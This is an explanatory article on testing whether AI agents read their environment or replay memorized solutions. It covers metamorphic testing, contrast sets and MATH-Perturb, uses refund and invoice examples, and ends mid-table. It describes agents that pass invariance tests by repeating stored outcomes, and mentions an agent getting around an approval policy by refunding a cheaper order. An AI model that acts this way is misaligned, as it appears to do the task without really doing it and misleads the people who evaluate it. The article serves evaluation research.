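# Testing whether AI agents read their environment or repeat memorized solutions, by changing the state so that the right outcome changes

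## What an output-changing test is and where the idea comes from

An output-changing test checks whether an AI agent works from the records, files or pages in front of it or repeats a solution it already had. The tester gives the agent a task, changes the agent's surroundings so that a different result becomes correct, and repeats the task in the same words. An agent that works from its surroundings will reach the new result, while one that repeats an old solution will return the old result, which is now wrong. The idea comes from software testing, where researchers have compared runs of a program on related inputs since the late 1990s. Researchers applied it to language systems before they applied it to agents.

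A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions as well as words. It acts through tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model calls them, such as searching a database, opening a file or sending a message. For example, an agent in an accounts office might be told to send a payment reminder to the customer with the largest overdue invoice. Marlow owes $4,200 and Adair owes $3,100, both past due, while Birch owes $5,000 that is due next month. A competent agent might list the invoices, exclude Birch's, look up Marlow's address and send the message. The agent's trajectory is this sequence of actions, together with what the agent observed after each one. The environment state is everything outside the agent that the task depends on and that the agent can inspect or change. In this example, it consists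 of the invoice table, the address book and the outbox.

Now suppose the tester swaps the invoices on Marlow's and Adair's accounts. The environment before the swap is the original state, and the environment after it is the edited state. The instruction is the same, but the reminder should now go to Adair. If the agent writes to Marlow again, it has given a stale answer, one that was correct in the original state but is wrong in the edited one. A replaying agent is one whose outcome comes from a stored or learned solution and not from the current state. The original run could not have shown whether the agent was replaying or had read the table, because either kind of agent would have written to Marlow.

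### Judging a program without an answer key

Software testers faced a related problem long before AI agents existed. Testing a program requires what testers call an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct, and many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the route uses real connections, but in a large network, checking that no shorter route exists is about as hard as the original problem.

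Chen and colleagues proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the two results. If the connections work in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the shortest route from A to B passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the total. A program that breaks either rule has a fault, and the tester can tell without knowing the correct distance. They called the method metamorphic testing because new test cases evolve out of old ones, and the rule connecting the runs is now called a metamorphic relation. They were especially interested in tests that a program had passed, which testers usually set aside as uninformative, and used them as the starting point for tests the program might fail.

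One example from Chen and colleagues contains both kinds of relation that matter for agents. A program solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a square table of coefficients, b is a column of known values and x is the list of unknowns. If the tester swaps two rows of A and the matching entries of b, only the order of the equations changes, so the solution must stay the same. If the tester swaps two columns of A, two of the unknowns trade places, so the matching entries of the solution must trade places too. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty program that correctly returned (0, 0, 1/3) for one system of three equations. Substituting that answer back into the equations would not have revealed the fault. After a swap of the second and third rows, the same program wrongly reported that the system had no solution.

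The row swap caught a bug in the arithmetic, but it would not have caught a program that ignored its input and always printed (0, 0, 1/3). Swapping the first and third columns would have caught that program, because the correct answer then becomes (1/3, 0, 0).

### Relations that keep the answer and relations that change it

Both kinds of relation fit into one line of notation. Let x stand for an input and f(x) for the correct output on that input. Let T stand for the change the tester makes, so that Tx is the input after the change. An invariance relation is a rule that the change should leave the correct output as it was:

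f(Tx) = f(x)

An output-changing relation is a rule that the change should alter the correct output in a known way:

f(Tx) = g(f(x))

Here g is the rule that turns the old correct output into the new one. In the column swap, T exchanges two columns of A and g exchanges two entries of the solution. In the accounts office, T exchanges the invoices of Marlow and Adair, and g swaps the names "Marlow" and "Adair" and leaves every other name unchanged. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) gives the same equation in different notation and treats invariance as the special case in which g does nothing. Machine-learning researchers call the general property equivariance. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) defines a function as equivariant to a change when its output changes predictably under that change. "Output-changing" covers only the cases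 where g does something.

The equations describe the correct function f, but the tester has a program P that may or may not compute f, so the test is whether P(Tx) = g(P(x)). *HOMRS* (2021) illustrates this with the sine function, for which sin(x + π) = −sin(x) at every angle. A tester can run the program at any angle and again at that angle plus π, then check that the two results differ only in sign, without needing a table of sines. Passing is weaker evidence than failing. A program that returned zero for every angle would pass, because zero equals minus zero. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition of correctness, so breaking it shows a fault, but satisfying it does not show that either output was right.

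The rule g uses only the old answer, which is not enough for many useful edits to records. Suppose the tester leaves the invoices unchanged and enters a payment from Marlow that clears its debt. The reminder should now go to whoever had the second-largest overdue invoice. The tester can't work out who that is from the name "Marlow" alone, and has to compute the correct outcome from the edited table. The result is a reference answer, the correct outcome for one particular state. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation broadly enough to allow for this, as a relation over all the inputs and outputs together. In practice, output-changing tests of agents still compare two runs, but they often need answer keys, which metamorphic testing was originally attractive for avoiding.

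### Edits that change the right answer in language

Researchers began using both kinds of relation to test language systems around 2020. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models one ability at a time with three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the model's output, such as a different place name in a customer's complaint. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a known way. Some directional tests specify only the direction of the change. For example, if the tester adds "You are lame." to a message about an airline, a model that rates sentiment should not rate the message as more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 34.6% of these tests, which used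 various negative phrases. Other directional tests specify the exact answer. For example, two duplicate questions about the population of England stop being duplicates if the tester changes England to Turkey in one of them. Tests of agents need to specify the exact answer, because an agent can change its output and still be wrong, for instance by switching from one wrong customer to another.

CheckList tested whether two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, could tell if two questions were duplicates. Each had been trained further on this task and was about 91% accurate on its standard benchmark. When the testers changed a person's name in both questions, which should have left the verdict the same, the models failed 11.8% and 9.4% of the time. When they changed the name in only one question, which should have made the verdict "not duplicates", the models failed 35.1% and 30.1% of the time.

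Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found a much wider gap of the same kind. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. Two of the relations apply to the task of naming the relationship between two entities in a text, and both swap the entities. If the relationship is symmetrical, as between siblings, the label should stay the same, and the models broke this rule in 6% of cases. If it is asymmetrical, as between an employer and an employee, the label should reverse, and the models broke this rule in 80% of cases, the highest rate of the 36.

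A violation in that figure means only that the second label was not the opposite of the first. It does not show that the model repeated itself. The models also did worse on this task than on the other three in the study, and all of them are now old. But Cho and colleagues named this relation among those with few false alarms, and the average over all 36 relations, 18%, would have hidden this result. Most relations in their catalogue are invariance relations. The next most common kind requires only that the output change, without specifying the new output.

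Another line of work asked people to write the edits. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A dataset that combines the original texts with these revisions is called counterfactually augmented data. A classifier trained on the original reviews got 79.3% of originals right but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing yields about 50%. Much of what it had learned was evidently which words happened to go with good or bad reviews, such as mentions of a film's genre. Such words are shortcut cues, which are features that point to the right answer in the original material without determining it. When trained on both versions, the classifier scored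 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revisions.

The purpose there was mainly to train better models, and the method has limits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) finds that the training helps less when editors change only a few of the features that bear on the answer, which is likely when they fall into simple editing habits. Testers face the same problem, since a set of similar edits tests for only one kind of error.

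Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edits of this kind only for testing. They built contrast sets for ten datasets. A contrast set is a small group of inputs close to an existing test item, written by experts so that the correct answer usually changes. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension with numbers and dates, a strong model fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it got every version right in only 39.0% of the sets. In some of the DROP edits, the experts kept the question and changed the dates in the passage so that a different event came first, which is very similar to the tests in the accounts office.

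Another possible explanation is that the edited items were harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of the datasets by answering the items themselves, with nobody answering items they had written. Human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, and the model's score fell further on each of the four datasets.

Contrast sets look like adversarial examples, since both are small edits on which models do badly, but Gardner and colleagues call the two "almost the methodological opposite" of each other. In an adversarial example, the correct answer stays the same and the model errs by changing its answer in response to something irrelevant. A contrast set changes the correct answer to catch models that keep giving the original one. Adversarial edits are often found by searching for whatever breaks a particular model, while the experts who wrote the contrast sets worked without seeing any model's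 answers, so that the edits would reflect the task rather than one system's quirks.

One case in the study looks like replay. A program that analyses sentence structure had to decide whether a phrase beginning with "with" belonged to the noun before it, as in "demanded talks with local US commanders", or to the verb, as in "demanded talks with great urgency". It got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the program almost always made the same choice for a given combination of words, whatever the rest of the phrase said. They also noted that contrast sets can show that a model's output fails to change with the correct answer near a given test item, but can't confirm that it reliably does, because no set of edits is complete.

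### When the input is a world to explore

In all of these language tests, the model received its whole input at once. An agent starts with only the instruction and has to call tools to find the relevant parts of the environment state, which makes up the rest of x. The tester's change T alters the state but not the instruction, so the agent can't detect the change from the instruction. An agent that never opens the invoice table will miss an edit there, even if it would have read the table carefully.

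The output is also different. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide to building such tests, defines the outcome of an attempt as the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a framework for building agent tests, describes a task as a move from an initial state to any of a set of acceptable final states, and a program checks whether the agent reached one. In an acceptable final state, everything that should have stayed the same is unchanged, so an agent that reminds Adair but also deletes Marlow's invoice fails the task.

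An output-changing test is scored on the final state, and Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) note in *A Matter of TASTE* that many different trajectories may be correct as long as they end in the target state. Comparing the sequences of tools called in the original and edited states therefore doesn't show whether the agent noticed the edit. For example, an agent that noticed it may still call the same tools in the same order, because the same search can return a different customer.

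Metamorphic testing has begun to account for this. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) introduces relations for agents that compare the end states of two runs instead of their wording. But each pair consists of two descriptions of a task that should lead to the same end state, so these are invariance relations. Seven of the eight relations in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise preserve meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) calls for new relations for agentic systems, but the example it offers is also an invariance relation, because under suitable constraints the final answer should stay the same when the system calls its agents in a different order.

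The tester has to adapt the end-state comparison for an output-changing test, because the two runs start from different states and their final states will differ even if the agent does exactly the same thing in both. In the accounts office, the invoice table differs between the two final states because the tester edited it before the second run. The tester therefore has to compare each final state with the target for its own starting state, which is a reminder to Marlow in the original state and a reminder to Adair in the edited one.

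## What tests of unchanged behaviour cannot detect

Most of the relations that testers have applied to agents require the outcome to stay the same. Suppose a tester rewords the accounts-office request five times, shuffles the invoice table and adds ten customers who owe nothing, and the agent writes to Marlow every time. Marlow is the right recipient in all of those runs, so an agent that reads the table and one that has merely stored the name would both pass, however many tests of this kind the tester adds.

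### An agent with one fixed outcome

The proof takes a few lines. As before, x is the input, here the request and the environment state together, and f(x) is the correct outcome. An outcome here is what the agent has done by the end of the run, such as sending one reminder to Marlow, so that a tester can compare outcomes from different starting states. A replaying agent R has stored the correct outcome for the original input x₀ and returns it whatever the input is:

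R(x) = f(x₀) for every x

By definition, the change T in any invariance relation leaves the correct outcome the same, so f(Tx₀) = f(x₀). The agent returns f(x₀) both before and after the change, so it passes whether the tester compares the two runs or checks them against an answer key. Applying several such changes one after another also leaves the correct outcome the same, so the agent passes every invariance test, however many the tester combines.

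Now let T be a change to the state in an output-changing test, which the tester scores against the reference answer f(Tx₀). The replaying agent still returns f(x₀), so it fails exactly when f(Tx₀) differs from f(x₀). An edit that leaves the correct outcome the same can't expose the agent, even if the tester meant to change the outcome. If the tester raises Adair's overdue invoice from $3,100 to $4,000, Marlow still owes more, so the correct outcome is unchanged and the agent passes.

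If the tester has no answer key, an agent can pass by repeating a stored outcome even when that outcome is wrong, just as a program that always returns zero passes the test of the sine function.

### Four agents and one refund

A slightly richer task shows which changes expose which faults. A customer-service agent has to refund a customer's most expensive delivered order. The customer has four orders:

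| Order | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A101 | $40 | Delivered |
| A102 (headphones) | $75 | Delivered |
| A103 | $90 | In transit |
| A104 | $62 | Delivered |

The correct outcome is a refund of $75 on A102. Four agents all produce it, in different ways:

- The reader finds the most expensive delivered order and refunds its listed price.
- The replayer always refunds A102 for $75.
- The headphones agent finds whichever order is for headphones and refunds its listed price. It relies on a shortcut cue, since the product has nothing to do with the request.
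- The switcher refunds A102 for $75 in the original situation. If anything is different, in the request or in the table, it rules out A102 and refunds the most expensive delivered order among the rest.

The tester then makes four changes, starting from the original each time. For each failure, the table gives the refund the agent made.

| Change | Correct outcome | Reader | Replayer | Headphones agent | Switcher |
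|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | A102, $75 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail (A104, $62) |
| Reorder the rows | A102, $75 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail (A104, $62) |
| Reprice A102 to $80 | A102, $80 | Pass | Fail (A102, $75) | Pass | Fail (A104, $62) |
| Mark A103 delivered | A103, $90 | Pass | Fail (A102, $75) | Fail (A102, $75) | Pass |

Rewording and reordering are invariance tests. A tester who ran only these tests would reject the switcher but couldn't tell the reader from the replayer or the headphones agent.

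Changing the price of A102 exposes the replayer, which never looks up the price. The right order is still A102, so the tester has to check the amount as well as the order number to catch this. The change doesn't expose the headphones agent, which reads the table but chooses the order by the wrong column.

Marking A103 delivered exposes the headphones agent, because the order to refund is no longer the one for headphones. It also exposes the replayer, but both agents refund A102 for $75, so the tester needs the repricing result to tell whether an agent ignored the table or misused it.

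The switcher passes when A103 is marked delivered, and more edits of that kind would not expose it. If an edit makes an order other than A102 the most expensive delivered one, that order is also the most expensive delivered order apart from A102, so the switcher refunds it at the right price. The switcher therefore passes every test in which the refund should go to a different order, just as the replayer passes every test in which nothing should change. The switcher fails the repricing test only because the refund should still go to A102. To catch it, a tester needs a case where the choice of order should stay the same, such as an invariance test.

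The switcher at least picks its new order sensibly. A worse agent would pass many of the relations that Cho and colleagues catalogued, because they require only that the output change. Under that rule, moving the refund from A102 to A101 would pass. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) reports tests of a robot controller with pairs of remembered histories that called for different choices. On one task, the robot moved differently in all 24 pairs but made the same choice for both histories in each pair, so it was right half the time.

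A tester can combine both requirements in one score. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, takes the share of cases in which the agent follows a decisive change and subtracts the share in which it changes its action because of an irrelevant cue. Jia's main tests supply the state in the prompt and have the model pick one of six actions, but the same calculation works for refunds. Here, marking A103 delivered is the decisive change, rewording and reordering are the irrelevant ones, and the tester scores only which order gets the refund. The reader scores 1 − 0 = 1. The replayer scores 0 − 0 = 0 and the switcher scores 1 − 1 = 0, so either fault brings the score down to 0.

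Older work on image recognition suggests that making a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes can also make it miss relevant ones. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that neural networks were too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also too insensitive to many relevant ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then found that defences against the first problem made the second worse. Some of the models they tested were mathematically guaranteed to keep the same label when a picture was altered slightly. Tramèr and colleagues kept their alterations within the guaranteed range but changed the pictures enough that people put them in a different class, and the models kept the old label. Agents may behave differently from image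 classifiers, but a developer who trained an agent only to pass invariance tests would reward it as much for repeating a memorized solution as for reading its environment.

### Recorded clicks can break

The proof about replaying agents assumes that the agent always produces the same outcome. Some agents instead replay stored actions, which can have different outcomes in different states. For example, an agent might have recorded "click the refund button in the second row". In the original table, that refunds A102. If the tester reverses the rows, the second row holds A103, which hasn't arrived, so the agent fails an invariance test.

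People who write scripts for web browsers know this problem well. According to *Locators*, a guide to Playwright, one of the main tools for such scripts, a script that picks a list item by its position may select "a completely different element" after the page changes. A script can also break when a developer renames a button in the page's code, even if the button still works. In *ReproBreak*, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026) examined 580 cases from four open-source projects in which developers had changed how a test script finds something on a page. In 449 of them, the old method no longer worked on the new page. They also cite an earlier analysis in which fragile references of this kind caused 73.6% of 1,065 breakages in web tests.

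Invariance tests therefore catch some replay, but they catch it because the recording is brittle. A sturdier recording will pass even if the agent doesn't read the table. In *EchoPath*, Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a picture of each thing it clicks. On a later run, it looks for the same picture on the current screen and adjusts the click. They recorded tasks at one screen resolution and replayed them at another, so that the old coordinates would miss. EchoPath also checks that the current state suits the recording, and returns to ordinary planning if it doesn't. A system with only the picture matching could find A102's row wherever it moved in the table and refund that order even when it was no longer the right one.

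Reordering is also an unreliable way to catch even brittle replay. If the tester swaps only the first and last rows, A102 stays in second place and the recording still works. A failure after reordering doesn't necessarily mean replay, since an agent that reads only the first few rows of a long table will fail too.

The click recorder would also score better than the replayer on one of the output-changing tests. If the shop's refund form fills in the price automatically, clicking the same button after the repricing refunds the correct $80. The recorder would still fail the test that marks A103 delivered, because it would keep refunding the second row.

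### Why one run is not enough

All of these comparisons require at least two runs. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that examining a single run cannot establish that the answer depended on the data, even if the agent opened the order table, compared the prices and gave a sound reason for its choice.

One paper studies agents that answer scientific questions by analysing data files. It calls an answer evidence-grounded if the answer responds properly to three kinds of edit. When an edit leaves the evidence intact, the answer should stay the same. When an edit removes the evidence, the agent should change its answer or report that the data don't support one. When an edit reverses the evidence so that it supports a different option, the agent should choose that option.

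Their proposition is that for any trajectory τ and answer a that an agent produced on data E, there are two possible agents that produce exactly τ and a on E but respond differently to some edit of E. An evaluator working only from the run on E therefore cannot determine whether the answer was grounded in the evidence.

To prove it, Zhang and Li construct the two agents. Both take the same actions on E, receive the same observations and give the same answer, a. When the data change to support a different answer, c′, one agent answers c′ and the other still answers a. The evaluator computes its score from the trajectory, the answer and the answer key for E. These are identical for both agents, so it must give them the same score, although only one follows the evidence.

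In the refund task, both agents could list the orders, see that A102 is the most expensive delivered one and refund it. After A103 arrives, one of them could read the new table and still refund A102, even though its first run looked exemplary. Repeating the original task wouldn't distinguish the agents, because they behave identically on it. Invariance tests wouldn't either, if they also behave identically whenever the correct outcome stays the same.

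The proposition shows that such a pair of agents can exist, but not that real agents often resemble the bad one. On one of Zhang and Li's questions, however, all 16 runs were correct both on the original data and after a harmless edit, but only 5 followed the evidence when it was reversed. The proposition also applies only to evaluators that work from the record of a run. For agents as simple as the four in the refund example, a tester could settle the question by reading their code.

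Scores based on what the agent looked at have the same weakness. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that trace faults in data systems to their source, and one of its scores measures how much of an accepted path of evidence the agent covered. The researchers reran the tasks and replaced each piece of evidence on that path with a notice that access was restricted when the agent first reached it. Few diagnoses changed. The researchers concluded that a high score shows that the agent covered the path, not that its diagnosis depended on every step. The evidence for this is limited because they used a single mid-range model, left other evidence for the same diagnosis available, and did not repeat the runs without masking to measure how much the diagnoses vary by chance.

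### What two suites for agents test

Two suites apply metamorphic testing to agents, and a replaying agent would do very well on both.

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* tests seven language models on 19 scientific problems. It uses seven invariance relations: repeating the problem unchanged, paraphrasing it, reordering its facts, lengthening it, shortening it, presenting it as an academic exercise, and presenting it as a business case. All but the first change the problem's text. The models had no records or files to inspect, so the suite does not test changes to the state of an environment.

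The researchers used a numerical measure of text similarity to score how close each answer's meaning was to that of a reference solution. They counted a response as stable if rewriting the problem changed this score by less than 0.05. The most stable model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 79.6%, but its average score was only 0.514. Hermes-4-70B had the highest average score, 0.667, and only 50.7% of its responses were stable. A program that printed the same sentence for every problem would be 100% stable, because its score on each problem would never change. The researchers also ran each version of a problem only once, with some randomness in the models' output, so part of the instability they measured may be due to chance.

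The eighth relation is a contrastive control, which adds a comparison with a different scenario or a common misconception. The researchers included it as a stress test because it doesn't strictly preserve the meaning of the problem. Every model did worse on it, with average drops ranging from 0.088 to 0.449. But the researchers scored the answers against the original reference solution, so a model that ignored the addition would have kept its score. The control measures how easily a model is distracted, not whether it can switch to a new correct answer.

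*ReliabilityBench* comes closer to the refund example, because its agents work with calendars, flight bookings, support tickets and shop orders, and a program checks the final state. Its relations could in principle require a different end state when the task description changes, but they usually require an equivalent one. The changes include synonyms, reordered constraints, irrelevant details, different date formats and corrections partway through the request. They affect only the description, so the records are the same in both runs.

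These tests do find real faults. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, agents succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original descriptions and 88.1% with the more heavily altered ones. An agent that replayed a correct stored booking would not show this 8.8-point drop, since none of the altered descriptions changes which booking is right. The suite also makes tools time out, refuse requests or return incomplete data, to test whether an agent can recover and still reach the same goal.

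Small changes to one of the suite's own tasks would turn it into an output-changing test. The agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob. The database lists flight BA-200 at 500 and flight AA-500 at 300, and the checking program looks for a confirmed booking for Bob on AA-500. An agent that always booked AA-500 would pass however the tester worded the request. That agent would fail if the tester left the request alone, cut the price of BA-200 to 200 and updated the checking program to expect BA-200. Without that update, the program would still mark a booking on AA-500 as correct.

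## Choosing what to change in the environment

A memorized solution to the refund task includes the refund amount, the customer order to refund, and the steps for issuing the refund. A tester can make any one of these wrong while leaving the others correct, and that choice determines which agents the test can catch.

A value edit changes a quantity in the correct outcome but keeps the steps and the object of the action the same. A selection edit changes which record meets the condition in the request, so the same steps now lead to a different record. A procedure edit changes the steps the agent must take to reach the goal, so the old steps fail or break a rule even when the agent has the right record and amount.

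Repricing A102 is a value edit, and marking A103 delivered is a selection edit. For a procedure edit, suppose the shop has a refund policy page that the agent can open. In the original state, the page allows the agent to issue any refund itself. In the edited state, it requires a manager's approval for refunds above $70, which the agent can request through a form. The customer still wants the same thing, and A102 is still the right order. But the correct outcome is now an approval request for $75 on A102, with no refund issued yet.

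| Edit | Change to the shop | Correct outcome | Catches an agent that | Misses an agent that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Reprice A102 from $75 to $80 | Refund of $80 on A102 | Stored the amount | Stored the order number, or looks for headphones, and reads the price |
| Selection | Mark A103 delivered | Refund of $90 on A103 | Stored the order number, or looks for headphones | Stored the steps and reads the orders |
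| Procedure | Require approval above $70 | Approval request for $75 on A102 | Stored the steps | Stored the order number and amount, and reads the policy |

An agent can pass the procedure edit and still fail the others, so the tester needs all three. For example, an agent that reads the policy page but has memorized "A102, $75" will file the right approval request without looking at a single order.

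The tester could also combine edits, for example by marking A103 delivered and adding the approval rule. The correct outcome is then an approval request for $90 on A103, which requires the agent to use both the orders and the policy. Failures are harder to interpret, but the wrong outcome sometimes shows which edit the agent missed. An agent that refunds $90 on A103 directly has missed the approval rule, and one that requests approval for A102 has missed the change to the orders.

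When editing a procedure, the tester must also choose whether the software enforces the new rule. If the refund form rejects the payment with the message "approval required", an agent that never opened the policy page can learn the rule from the error and recover. If the form accepts the payment anyway, only an agent that consulted the policy will get it right. The second version is a stricter test of reading, but it is fair only if the agent's standing instructions in both states include following the policy. Either way, the tester should check the order number, because an agent might get around the rule by refunding $62 on A104, which needs no approval.

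Edits are classified as value, selection or procedure edits by their effect on the correct solution, which may not be obvious from the field that the tester changes. Repricing A101 from $40 to $85 is a selection edit, even though the tester changes only a price, because it makes A101 the most expensive delivered order. If the shop had always required approval above $80, repricing A102 to $85 would change the procedure too.

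Changing a value in a task does not always change the right answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a question from a standard mathematics test: for how many integers n greater than 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power? Given only the opening words, up to "n > 1 is", the model Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question and the correct answer, 7. It had evidently memorized the question, and perhaps the answer. Changing the exponent from 24 to 30 would not show whether it had memorized the answer, because the answer is the number of divisors of the exponent, leaving out 1, and that is 7 for both. Changing the exponent to 36 would work, since the answer becomes 8.

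### When an agent has memorized the procedure

An agent might have memorized these steps: list the orders, discard any that haven't arrived, find the highest price among the rest and refund it. This agent passes both the value edit and the selection edit because it reads the prices and delivery statuses afresh each time. The memorized steps give the correct refund for every table as long as the policy stays the same.

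It would be odd to call this a fault, since a clerk who has learned the job works the same way. The agent isn't a replaying agent in the sense used here, because its outcome depends on the current state. The fault, if there is one, is using the method without checking that it still applies. For example, one agent might open the policy page, see that it may issue the refund itself, and do so, while another might issue the refund without ever looking at the page. Both will produce the same refunds until the policy changes.

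Value and selection edits alone can therefore show that the agent uses the records, but not that it would notice a new rule. This limitation matters a lot if the agent will work somewhere the rules change often, such as a shop that rewrites its refund policy every month.

### Simple and hard edits in MATH-Perturb

The best evidence on this difference comes from mathematics, where it is relatively clear which method a problem requires. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote a simple and a hard version of each. The original method still works on the simple version, which usually changes only the numbers, but fails on the hard version. Both edits had to change the answer and be as small as possible. Simple edits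 are mostly value edits, and hard edits are procedure edits. Selection edits have no clear counterpart, because these problems contain no records to choose from.

One of the original problems seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random to give a presentation, and asks for the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and 10 of these are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the question is how likely it is that the first presenter was sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 qualify, because any of the ten people could be the second presenter and the two neighbours can go in either order. The answer is therefore 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three had to be sitting together, but then reduced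 the problem to the original one and answered 1/12. It was wrong in ten of 20 attempts, and three of those errors were of this kind.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Original | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
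| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Simple edits made almost no difference to the two strongest models, so a tester who used only simple edits would have found little wrong with those models. But MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, did much worse after simple edits to those of the 279 problems that come from the part of MATH developers use for training. It scored 32.3% on the original versions of these problems and 7.3% on the edited versions. On problems from the part reserved for testing, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the edited versions. Most of its apparent skill on the training problems depended on their exact original form.

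Every model did worse on the hard edits, but memorization accounts for only part of the drop. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each of two models, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. The samples are small, and deciding why a model went wrong involves judgement. Still, most of the errors had other causes, such as algebra slips, missed cases or gaps in knowledge, which one would expect on harder problems.

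For 15 of the 18 models, less than 10% of the errors on the hard edits matched the original problem's answer. A model that applies an old method to new numbers will often get a new wrong answer, so a tester who looks only for the old outcome can miss an agent that is repeating old steps.

In another experiment, the researchers showed each model the original problem and its solution before the edited version. This helped nearly all the models on the simple edits, where they could copy the method. On the hard edits, it let models solve some problems they had previously got wrong but misled them on others they had got right, and the net gain for most models was under 5%.

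All of these models are now old, and the unedited problems have become too easy to show differences between the leading models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 problems from the same collection, stopped taking new models because scores had saturated. Gemini 3 Pro led it in January 2026 with 96.4%. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-simple* and *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard* give more recent scores on the edited problems for some open models. In results from February 2026, DeepMath scored 72.0% on the simple edits and 53.0% on the hard ones without further training, and Qwen2.5 scored 59.5% and 33.7%, so the gap was still wide in these models. These figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap in today's strongest models, which are far better at mathematics.

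Two differences matter when applying the design to agents. First, an agent has to look at whatever was edited, such as the policy page. Second, Huang and colleagues gave the models in their study no tools, because they found that a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. An agent that can run code might get through a hard edit this way without recognising that the usual method no longer works.

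An agent may also open the page and still repeat the memorized solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, raised this reading but rejected it as trivial. It then assumed the infertility was temporary and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. A model without extended reasoning got the puzzle right. An agent could likewise read the new refund policy, explain it away and issue the refund.

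### Separating a cue from the true condition

Selection edits are the main way to catch an agent that relies on a shortcut cue, but the tester has to know which cues the agent might be using. Gardner and colleagues found two in DROP, the reading test whose passages they edited. The most common answer to "How many" questions was 2, and questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the passage. A model could do fairly well by using these patterns.

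For an agent that works with records, the obvious cues to change are a record's name, its position in the list, how recent it is and whether it has the largest number. A tester with a large set of tasks can check these cues before running any agent. The tester writes a crude rule for each one, such as "always choose the first row" or "always choose the newest record", applies it to every task and counts how often it finds the right record. If a rule does much better than chance, the edits should break the link between that cue and the right record.

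Running the agent without the records can reveal cues that the tester didn't think of. When Zhang and Li did this with their questions about biological data, the Claude agents answered 83% correctly, compared with 95% when they had the data. They could therefore reach most of the answers from what they already knew or by ruling out the other options. Gene names were a likely cue, since biologists associate many of them with particular kinds of cell. When the researchers hid the names in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Order numbers have no such associations, so an agent that picks A102 without seeing the table has probably encountered the task before.

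Let s(x) be the record that meets the true condition in state x and, for each cue on the tester's list, let c(x) be the record that the cue points to. A cue can explain a success in the original state x₀ only if c(x₀) = s(x₀). To separate the cue from the condition, an edit T must make c(Tx₀) ≠ s(Tx₀). In an output-changing test, the simplest such edit leaves the cue where it is and makes a different record meet the condition.

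The next table applies this to the refund task, with the newest order in the last row. Each column after the original shows a separate selection edit.

| Rule | Original | Mark A103 delivered | Mark A102 in transit | Reprice A101 to $85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive delivered order (correct) | A102 | A103 | A104 | A101 |
| Headphones | A102 | A102 | A102 | A102 |
| Second row | A102 | A102 | A102 | A102 |
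| Newest order | A104 | A104 | A104 | A104 |
| Highest price, delivered or not | A103 | A103 | A103 | A103 |

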